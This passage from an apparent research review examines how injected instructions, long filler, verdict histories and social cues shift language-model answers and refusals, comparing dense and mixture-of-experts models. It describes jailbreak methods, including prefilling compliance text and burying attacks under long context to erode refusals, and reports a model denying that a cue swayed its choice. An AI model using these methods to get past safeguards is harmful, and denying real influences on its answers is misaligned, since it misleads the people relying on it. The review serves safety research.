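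Instructions injected into the context may act differently in dense and mixture-of-experts models. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a clear internal site in dense models where a change at one token could reverse the decision to comply. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same kind of change reversed at most 6% of decisions, compared with 4% for a random control. The decision may be spread over several experts or tokens, but the paper does not establish what role routing plays.

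### Whether a few experts hold the safety behaviour

If refusals depended on a few experts, earlier text that sent tokens to other experts could weaken those refusals. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson looked for this dependence in three open models. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), they report that refusal was spread unevenly across the architecture and that no single mechanism governed it. The signals of refusal inside the experts also differed from those in the routing.

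*RARE* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the router decides whether to refuse. It compared a model's routing on a refusal and on a compliant reply to the same harmful request. Routing differed much less between these replies than between replies to different requests, and translation, coding and harmful requests each had distinct patterns, so the router seems to respond mainly to the topic.

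*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model appear safer by changing which experts it relies on, without correcting the experts that produce unsafe replies. The paper proposes holding the routing fixed while training corrects those experts. If the problem is common, a model could pass a safety test with no earlier context but behave less safely when earlier context changes its routing. Dense models would not have this form of context sensitivity, but the link between routing and behaviour in long contexts still needs testing.

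### Other requests in the same batch

One direct comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models concerns batching, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about conversation history. Servers often process requests from several users together, in a batch. The model cannot read the other requests, because they are not in its context, but they can change the order of the hardware's arithmetic and introduce tiny rounding differences.

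In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one fixed prompt in five batch settings, with each model always choosing its most likely next token. In the first run, the dense model Qwen3-8B produced two different replies across the five settings, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four. When Verma repeated the whole test five times, Qwen3-8B fell to one reply and Qwen3-30B-A3B to two, the same number as the dense model Qwen3-14B. Only gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from another developer, varied more, with an average of 3.8 different replies.

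Rounding could matter more when two experts have nearly equal scores, as in the routing example above. But Verma did not record which experts ran, and the models also differ in size and design. The results support only the conclusion that the mixture-of-experts models tested were at least as sensitive to batching as the dense ones.

The effect adds noise to research on context. If an experimenter runs a question alone and then reruns it with added context in a busy batch, they may mistake a rounding difference for the influence of context. Repeating the original prompt under the same batch settings would show how often that happens.

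### Dense and mixture-of-experts models under the same pressure

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models under pressure. Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open models that four other AI assistants had all given the same wrong answer, then counted how many initially correct answers each model abandoned for the wrong one.

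On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the 12 dense models switched an average of 22.7% of their correct answers, and the 9 mixture-of-experts models switched 24.7%. The dense models switched more often on hard science questions (57.8% compared with 54.0%) and on factual questions without answer options (72.3% compared with 68.6%). These gaps are small compared with the variation between individual models, whose rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. The number of active parameters did not predict the switch rate, with a correlation of 0.01 on MMLU.

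The averages combine older and newer models. The two mixture-of-experts models from before 2025 had the highest rates in their group, 83.7% and 59.0%, while the other seven averaged 11.4%. One of those seven, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons before it answers, while the others had to answer immediately. Hussain and Nielbo regard the effect of architecture as an open question.

Models from the same developer show how much the generation matters. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers that each model switched.

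| Developer | Model | Type | MMLU | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | Dense | 8.7 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| Google | Gemma 4 26B-A4B (newer) | Mixture-of-experts | 9.2 | 38.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-32B | Dense | 18.8 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (newer) | Mixture-of-experts | 3.4 | 23.9 | 43.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 24B (newer) | Dense | 16.1 | 57.6 | 55.0 |
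| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture-of-experts | 59.0 | 93.8 | 80.0 |

The mixture-of-experts model did much better than the dense model in the Qwen pair and much worse in the Mistral pair. In both pairs, the newer model did better. Results for the Google pair were mixed. Differences in training could explain all three results.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) compared two models of the same generation, the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on harmful requests in many wordings. With the default prompt, the dense model complied with 25.4% of requests and the mixture-of-experts model with 26.9%. Another version of the prompt lowered those rates to 19.0% and 17.7%, a slightly larger drop for the mixture-of-experts model. After the same safety fine-tuning, both almost never complied, with 9 and 25 failures in 22,971 trials. The two models behaved almost alike even though the dense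 model has about nine times as many active parameters. However, this is only one pair of models, and the test measured refusals of single requests, not the effect of a long history.

Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, had Gemma models play two characters arguing over payment for a sword, while software tracked each character's goals. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, kept the dispute open in all three scenes. So did the official dense models with 12 and 31 billion parameters, while models with about 4 billion tended to fall into repetitive dialogue. This suggests that total parameter count matters more than active parameter count, but the result is hard to interpret with only three scenes per model.

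In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how far a new sentence changed the probability a model gave to a claim. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the sentence had a clearly larger effect when the prompt presented it as something learned than as something "someone said". The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, and the small dense Qwen3.5-4B. Jhang lists the share of active parameters as one possible influence on how models update, but did not isolate its effect.

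### A comparison that would isolate the architecture

None of these studies isolates the effect of routing on contextual influence. Doing so would require at least three models with the same training data and post-training, for example a 30B-A3B model (30 billion total parameters, 3 billion active), a dense model with 3 billion parameters and a dense model with 30 billion. Researchers would test all three with the same false statements, user opinions and worked examples. Measuring the margin and the push separately would show whether each varies with the number of active parameters, the total number or neither.

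Researchers have already trained models matched in these ways, but they were comparing general performance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared an 85-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model with two dense models, one that used the same computation per token and one with the same total number of parameters. The mixture-of-experts model predicted text better than the first and worse than the second. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models at the 2-billion-parameter scale and over 50 at 7 billion for *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*.

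Li, Xuyang and colleagues also kept the total training computation equal. A mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token, so it must process more text to match a dense model. They reused text to keep the data budget equal, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. Since a model's knowledge affects its resistance to influence, it would be cleaner to give every model the same text once, even though the large dense model would then take about ten times as much computation to train as the 30B-A3B one.

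The closest released substitute is the Gemma 4 family. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) notes that the 26B-A4B model has about as many active parameters as the dense E4B, roughly 4 billion. The 26B-A4B's total parameter count is close to that of the dense 31B. Hussain and Nielbo tested only the 26B-A4B, so running their prompts on the other two would be an easy first step. But the 26B-A4B has 30 layers, the E4B has 42 and the 31B has 60, so a difference between them could come from depth.

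To test whether earlier context shifts answers by changing which experts the model uses, researchers could record which experts process a question on its own, then add the context and force the model to use the same experts for the question. If the answers shifted just as much, the context would be acting through attention and the experts' computations, as it does in a dense model. If they shifted less while the model's other abilities remained intact, part of the influence would depend on routing. Comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model would not show this, even if the two were well matched.

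## Tests that lengthen the context

Developers advertise a model's context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts. Verma describes the window as an input limit, because retrieving a fact and reasoning over several facts can fail at different lengths. "Long context" can mean the window, how well a model uses text throughout it, or how much of it a prompt fills. For example, a model may accept a million tokens, start to miss details at 100,000, and mostly receive prompts of 5,000.

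Most experiments add text to a fixed model's prompt and measure what changes, so they vary only how much of the context window is full. To learn how long-context ability affects the results, researchers would have to give the same test to several models that differ in that ability.

Views differ on whether better long-context skill makes a model harder or easier to shift. An instruction at the start of the context could stay effective however much text follows, but so could everything else in the context, including a false statement from 80,000 tokens earlier or a long run of harmful examples. Both effects could occur in the same model, so a test that tracks only the system prompt will tend to suggest that long-context skill makes models harder to shift, while a test that tracks only an early falsehood will tend to suggest the opposite.

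### Refusals in prompts of up to 200,000 tokens

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added filler to tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless ones, all with simulated tools. The researchers used a checklist to score how much of each task the agent completed and another model to judge whether the agent had refused. They used only the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so poor planning could not explain a failure.

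The filler was 1,000 to 200,000 tokens long and was either random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks that the model had to ignore. It went either between the system prompt and the task or after the task. The results below are for the four models with random tokens after the task.

| Model | Advertised window | Success on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
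|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, reaching zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 percentage points | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test | Very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest test |

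Two of these results are uncertain. The paper's abstract gives Grok's refusal rate as about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, but its results section reports that the rate fell by half, which would leave it at about 40%. The paper also includes a DeepSeek result at 200,000 tokens, well beyond the context window it lists for that model.

The size of the advertised context window did not predict how refusal rates changed. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast have the two largest windows, but refusals rose in one and fell in the other. Window size did not predict task success either, since DeepSeek has the smallest window and its success rate fell far less than that of either model. Four models are too few to show that large windows do harm, but these results show that a large window does not guarantee stable refusal rates or task success.

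A model can refuse less often without doing more harm if it also loses the ability to complete tasks. At 200,000 tokens Grok could not complete harmless tasks, so it could not complete harmful ones either, whether or not it agreed to try. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its success on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying these two factors gives 0.32, so extra refusals and lost ability could together account for the whole drop. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000, but its ability was even lower.

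Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals in very long contexts. Grok sometimes refused harmless tasks too. Some refusals came only after the model had called a tool, by which point an agent may have completed part of a harmful task, such as finding a victim's details before declining to write a threatening email. In Grok, the proportion of these late refusals grew with context length.

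The kind of filler mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by related factual text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks, which add competing instructions as well as length. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance declined more slowly when random filler came before the task, which left the task right next to the reply. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models struggle to attend across a large gap between an instruction and its execution. If so, the distance between the model's reply and the text it needs matters as well as the total length.

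### Distance between a system prompt and an attack

A system prompt is usually the text farthest from the model's answer. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested how well its protection lasts by inserting up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and an attack. They attacked Qwen3.5-4B with two fixed templates that instruct a model to turn its own refusal into compliance.

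The researchers compared two system prompts with interventions inside the model. One prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other was an abridged version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. The simplest intervention, refusal steering, adds a vector that separates harmful from harmless requests. The others were small sets of extra parameters, trained on about 18,000 synthetic documents in which an AI follows the constitution. In some versions, the researchers subtracted the effect of similar documents without content about values. All the interventions act at every token, so unlike the prompts, they don't get further away as the text grows.

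Without filler, the short safety prompt raised the share of attacks the model resisted by 20.5 percentage points, and the constitution prompt by 43.2. Refusal steering raised it by 34.4 points, and the best trained intervention by about 55. As the filler grew, the system prompts helped less, and eventually the model resisted less often than it did with the same filler and no system prompt. The interventions kept working at every length.

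Context length also affected the model when it had no defence. It resisted 44.8% of attacks with no filler, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens, 50.6% with 16,384, 45.9% with 32,768 and 35.9% with 65,536. A moderate amount of filler helped slightly and a large amount hurt, so comparing only the shortest and longest contexts would have missed the rise.

Lowet and Kurzeja argue that a system prompt works through attention to its tokens, which weakens with distance. This would explain why the protection shrinks, but not why resistance eventually falls below the level without a system prompt. If the model had simply stopped attending to the prompt, resistance should return to that level. The experiment also changed total length and distance from the system prompt together. Placing the same filler before the system prompt would keep the length and remove the distance.

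The evidence comes from one small model and one type of attack. Lowet and Kurzeja left out their other attacks because filler greatly changed even the undefended model's response to them. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so this model may lose a distant prompt sooner than a standard transformer would. Refusal steering and the versions with subtraction also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

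### The attention-decay hypothesis

Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If it divided the weight evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would receive 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 100,000. The attention-decay hypothesis is that instructions lose their effect because their share of attention shrinks in roughly this way.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, Llama 2 70B chat had drifted away from its own prompt and begun to adopt its partner's. The researchers then tracked attention to the system prompt in Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they plotted, the prompt's share fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly constant within a turn.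 If attention had been spread evenly across the context, the share would have fallen within turns too. Li and colleagues call this "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay, and the plotted head came from the 7B model, not the 70B model whose drift they had measured.

Later work has often repeated the idea without establishing whether it is correct. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats falling attention to the prompt as a sign that a model is using its instructions less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still calls attention decay a hypothesis. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to rank instructions, examines attention to the system prompt to help explain its results, but warns that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

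The best causal evidence comes from Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Because the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank with the number of tokens t since the prompt, approximately as

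difference ∝ t^(−α)

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. With α = 0.6, ten times the distance leaves a quarter of the difference. Xiang also proved that under certain conditions the difference must eventually vanish, but the bound is far too loose to predict anything at the lengths tested.

Xiang then raised the model's attention to the prompt as the text grew, which could stop or even reverse the fading. A mild version made models follow instructions more often, although they also began to echo the instruction in their replies. Attention to the prompt therefore affects how well a model follows it. In conversations, however, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with length, so the benefit may come from more attention overall rather than from offsetting the fading. Attention weights were also a poor measure of how much information passes from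 the prompt, because trained models put a lot of weight on the first token whatever it contains.

The models had only 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the text was about 2,000 tokens long. The exponents were similar in the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, so there is no sign that size alone slows the fading. But the range of model sizes and text lengths is too small to predict how a current model behaves at 100,000 tokens.

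Xiang found that the traces of two unrelated prompts faded at about the same rate as those of two prompts that differed by a single word. The size of the difference affected only how large the trace was at the start. If the rate of fading does not depend on what the text says, a model that forgets more slowly will retain both early falsehoods and early rules for longer. Early text can also persist through the model's own output. When models continued freely, the prompt's language remained detectable in what they wrote, so if a prompt starts a model writing in French, each French sentence it writes reinforces the prompt's influence.

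### Level accuracy and changed answers

The studies above mostly report averages, which can hide large shifts in the answers to individual questions. Suppose a model answers four questions many times, with and without a long irrelevant passage before them.

| Question | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | −50 |
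| C | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| D | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but the model's usual answer to B went from right to wrong and its usual answer to C from wrong to right. The average change, regardless of direction, is 25 points. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) call this measure instability. They also report the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

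In the main tests, the researchers put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. These words contain no claims or examples and share almost nothing with the question. Each model answered every question 20 times without this context and 20 times with it, using ten different contexts. The researchers subtracted an estimate of how much answers change by chance when a question is repeated. These are the results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

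| Model | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
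| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but it fell by almost 20 points on the questions where it dropped most. The same treatment raised Gemini's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 8.5 points, so overall accuracy does not always stay the same.

The changes were reproducible within a model, but different models were vulnerable on different questions, and the correlation between models averaged zero on MMLU-Pro. Questions on which a model already wavered were somewhat more likely to change (a correlation of 0.21), as expected if small truth margins are easier to overcome. Wavering did not predict whether the change was for better or worse.

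Lengthening the context changed which questions were affected as well as how strongly. As few as ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, losses on the worst-hit questions kept growing for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4, the question-by-question effects of 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those of 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those of 10,000.

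When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3, and the drop in its worst-hit tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. Post-training increased instability in the models whose base and tuned versions Zhang and colleagues could compare. With 1,000 tokens of context, instability was 3.7 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 in the tuned version. For Gemma 4 12B, it was 6.7 in the base version and 8.4 in the tuned version. These figures are calculated from the probability of the correct option, so the sharper probabilities of tuned models may explain part of the increase.

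DeepSeek's refusal rate changed little up to 50,000 tokens in the AgentHarm tests, but the model may have begun to accept some requests it had refused and to refuse others it had accepted. Hadeliya and colleagues also used the same random tokens for every model, so quirks of that sequence may have affected their results. Using several sequences and comparing the outcome request by request would deal with both problems.

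### Do models with better long-context scores shift more?

No study seems to have correlated models' long-context scores with how far earlier context shifts their answers. Long-context benchmarks measure whether a model can find and use information when a task calls for it, but not whether early text sways an answer when it should not.

According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models have largely saturated RULER, the standard test, but not the newer OOLONG. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several frontier models did well on easier tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, but their performance collapsed on harder ones. It is therefore misleading to give a single length at which a model stops working without specifying the task.

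*ATLAS* (2026) comes closest to providing the data needed for a comparison. It reports scores for 26 models at eight context lengths, with separate summaries for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and up to a million. When a prompt exceeds a model's window, the test cuts out the middle of the text, so scores at the greatest lengths depend on both the model's window size and its ability. A fair comparison would use only lengths that every model accepts.

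The existing results can't simply be combined. GPT-5.4 is the only model tested in both PredicateLongBench and Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, and tests with made-up words measure susceptibility to noise, not to an early instruction or claim. A high retrieval score also wouldn't show that a model is unaffected by longer context. Du, Tian and colleagues added blank spaces and found that extra length can worsen a model's reasoning even when its retrieval is perfect.

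A better starting point would be two models that differ mainly in long-context ability. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a promising pair, Luna and Sol. Luna, a budget model, scored 41.3% on MRCR, a test of long-context recall, against 91.5% for Sol, but comes close to flagship level in most other respects. Researchers could place a rule at the start of one set of prompts and a false statement at the start of another, add the same filler to both, and measure how much each affects the answers at several context lengths. If long-context ability mainly helps a model keep following instructions, the rule should last longer in Sol, but the false statement should have no more effect than in Luna. If it preserves the influence of all earlier context, both should last longer in Sol. Differences in training could still affect the result, so researchers would need to repeat the test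 with other pairs.

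## Released models given the same fixed context

Pairs as close as Luna and Sol are rare, so most evidence on current models comes from a looser design. Researchers give a range of released models the same earlier text and the same question, compare how far their answers shift, and look for patterns by size, developer or release date. The method needs only the models' replies, so it can include commercial models. Fixing the text keeps the comparison fair, because models that each held their own conversation would soon be responding to different contexts.

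### Why released models cannot isolate a cause

Released models usually differ in size, data and safety training all at once. Testing two of them on more questions gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them, but does not show how much each of these differences contributes to it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of model size by training their own family of models on the same text, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) did with five Chinese-language models.

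Outsiders can't do that for commercial models, and the companies publish too little for them to correct for the differences. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found them especially secretive about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the criteria and the set of companies also changed.

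A commercial service may also add a hidden system prompt or a filter on the replies. An open model that a researcher runs locally has neither, so comparing the two means comparing a whole service with a model alone.

### Histories of yes-or-no verdicts

Companies that use language models as judges often put many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the earlier verdicts affect the next one, using 84,088 calls to 12 models. Some of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and the rest were open Llama and Qwen models run locally. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy.

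Each task had 21 test items. The models judged every item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, usually ten times per condition. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also correct, with bad code rejected and good code approved.

Temkit's score is the change in the probability of the history's majority answer, or of "no" when the history was balanced. It averaged −0.054, a drop of about five percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is that average divided by the spread of the scores, was small at −0.17. Even so, the model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history.

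Temkit concludes that models follow the prevailing verdict, with an extra pull toward "no". But a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less likely, so the converted scores support the opposite conclusion.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

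Every kind of history moved answers toward "yes", and a mostly-"no" history moved them furthest. In the code task, every history tested also raised the token probability of "yes" in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, from starting values of 0.13 and 0.14. The headline figure of five points therefore averages positive and negative scores that partly cancel. The average movement toward "yes" is about nine points.

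Some of this movement may be an improvement. A third of the code samples were clearly good, yet GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% when it judged them alone. Seeing a run of sound verdicts could move a model toward a more reasonable standard. A model may also rate a borderline program higher after a series of terrible ones, which would explain why histories of mostly "no" verdicts had the largest effect.

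A control experiment supports the idea that earlier judgments affect later answers whatever their balance. Fifty balanced verdicts reduced "no" answers in the code task by 30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 in Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty factual questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, reduced them by only 5 and 18 points, respectively.

The effect was larger on items where a model's repeated answers had varied most (d = −0.36) than on items it had always answered the same way (d = −0.15). A smaller starting margin between possible answers on the items the model was unsure about would produce this difference.

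### Five turns and fifty

Five earlier verdicts had the same average effect as fifty. Temkit takes this as a sign that models detect a pattern quickly and do not accumulate evidence. Hu and colleagues' bounded-drift theorem does not explain the plateau, because it covers repetitions of identical text and these verdicts concerned different items. The plateau did not appear in every measurement. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 between 5 and 50 verdicts when the history was mostly "no", and by 0.13 when it was mostly "yes".

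Temkit also placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn conversation. The scores, averaged over the same two models, were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough. But the two models averaged about −0.38 (−0.30 and −0.45) after a wholly balanced history, so the five biased turns may have had no effect.

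### Differences between the twelve models

Within OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges, the larger models had scores closer to zero.

| Model | Average score, in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −12.0 | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.8 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.7 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.0 | −0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.1 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −7.1 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.4 | −0.27 |
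| Qwen3 4B | +2.5 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | +3.2 | +0.10 |

Temkit presents the improvement from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.2 as the only credible sign that size helps. But GPT-5.2 also belongs to a later generation, so the improvement could come from its training. The differences from Haiku to Opus are within the margin of error. Among the Gemini models, the smaller Flash did better than Pro, but a daily limit on calls left much less data for both, and Pro had to reason briefly before answering while Flash did not.

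The two Qwen3 models in the table shifted the other way. The figure for Qwen3 30B is uncertain because a crash and a faulty restart produced 2,186 duplicate results. Keeping the first copy of each gives a d of +0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Keeping the last copy, or choosing at random, gives a distinguishable effect of +0.17 to +0.22. Under the scoring rule, a positive number means moving toward the history's majority answer, or toward "no" after a balanced history, although Temkit calls this pattern contrarian.

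The scoring rule also makes the models hard to rank. If a model's share of "yes" answers rises by 10 points after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and by 20 points after a mostly-"yes" one, its scores are −10, −10 and +20. These average zero, so the model would look stable even though its answers shifted in all three cases.

Temkit's software could not classify 7.1% of all answers as yes or no. The share was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Opus 4.6, which often replied that it depended. The overall d would be −0.03 if all the unclassified answers had counted against the effect, and −0.32 if they had all counted in its favour. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2.

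### Moral choices pushed in both directions

The direction of a shift in answers is easier to interpret when researchers test the same cue in both directions, as Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In their main task, a form of moral triage, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had one to ten members.

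Each question came without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. There were seven kinds:

- a user's stated preference
- an emotional appeal
- a survey result
- a vague rumour
- a remark about what a helpful assistant would choose
- a role, such as "You are a poor person"
- three worked examples in which the favoured group won despite being smaller

The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points, with shifts of 17.7 points on BBQ (a test of social stereotypes) and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas (a set of everyday moral choices). Repeating the questions without a cue changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance explains little of the shift.

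Some cues backfired, moving choices away from the group they favoured. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the triage task and 10.5% on BBQ, but almost none on DailyDilemmas, where the cues favoured a value such as honesty instead of a group. In a separate trial about evacuating residents from a wildfire, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose a public-housing area over a wealthy one 86% of the time. A survey favouring the wealthy area cut that to 52%, but one favouring the public-housing area also cut it, to 67%.

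A model that splits its choices evenly without cues can still be easier to push one way than the other. Without cues, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning showed no clear preference between men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but when told it was female, it chose to save the women 99% of the time. In the triage task, 44% of the cases that looked neutral without a cue had a significant imbalance of this kind.

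The five models differed in how far their triage choices shifted and how often the significant effects backfired. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, followed by the result with reasoning.

| Model | Average shift, in points | Effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22, 22 | 3%, 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18, 18 | 10%, 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16, 12 | 30%, 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16, 12 | 25%, 7% |
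| GPT-5.2 | 7, 7 | 75%, 27% |

DeepSeek V3.2's choices moved three times as far as GPT-5.2's, and release date cannot explain the gap because both models date from late 2025. GPT-5.2 moved least, but context still affected it, and without reasoning most of its significant shifts went opposite to the intended direction. When the researchers asked about choices that had backfired, in 78% of cases the model identified the cue but denied that it had mattered. Written reasoning from several models suggests that some backfires are overcorrections, in which the model treats the cue as an invitation to discriminate and leans the other way.

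### What reasoning changed

In the triage task, reasoning cut the effect of social cues (user preferences, emotional appeals and roles) by an average of 65%, measured in log-odds, but more than tripled the effect of the worked examples. On BBQ, it weakened the social cues only slightly and again more than tripled the effect of the examples. Average sensitivity to context therefore fell with reasoning in the triage task but rose on BBQ in three of the four models compared.

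Blandfort and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model discounts social pressure on principle but treats examples as evidence of a hidden rule in the task. The design of the triage task may also contribute. Without cues, the models chose the larger group in 97% of conditions with reasoning and 82% without it. When models favor the larger group this consistently, a user's preference is less able to change their answers, whereas the examples directly contradict the pattern. This second explanation can't apply to BBQ, which has no group sizes.

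The shifts measured with biased examples also exclude questions for which the model gave no valid answer. With reasoning, Qwen3 235B often failed to give a valid answer when the prompt contained such examples, and the failure rate reached 61% when the examples favoured rich people.

### Harmful requests to 32 open models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons, with 4.6 million calls. They gave five sets of harmful requests to 32 open models from 13 families. The models had 3 to 235 billion parameters and were released between September 2023 and December 2025. Some requests used known jailbreak techniques. In further tests, the researchers added text written as though the model had already decided to comply, either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply.

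The added text raised the rate of unsafe replies far more when placed at the start of the reply (by 34.6 points with reasoning and 41.4 without) than at the end of the user's message (by 2.8 and 5.0 points). This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the reply.

The researchers ranked the models by their worst results across these placements. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest families, and Seed-OSS, Mistral v0.3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were the most vulnerable. Size did not generally correlate with safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek models were less safe. The three safest models were all mixture-of-experts models that reason before answering, but Li, Zhen and colleagues consider the effect of architecture unclear because the models' safety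 training was not comparable.

Their results on reasoning depend partly on how they scored replies. On one set of requests without added text, four models gave unsafe replies 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without. A reply counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. With reasoning, the rate for final answers alone was 10.8%, so most of the gap came from the reasoning text. But when the strongest version of the added text opened the reply, reasoning lowered the average unsafe rate by 5.8 points.

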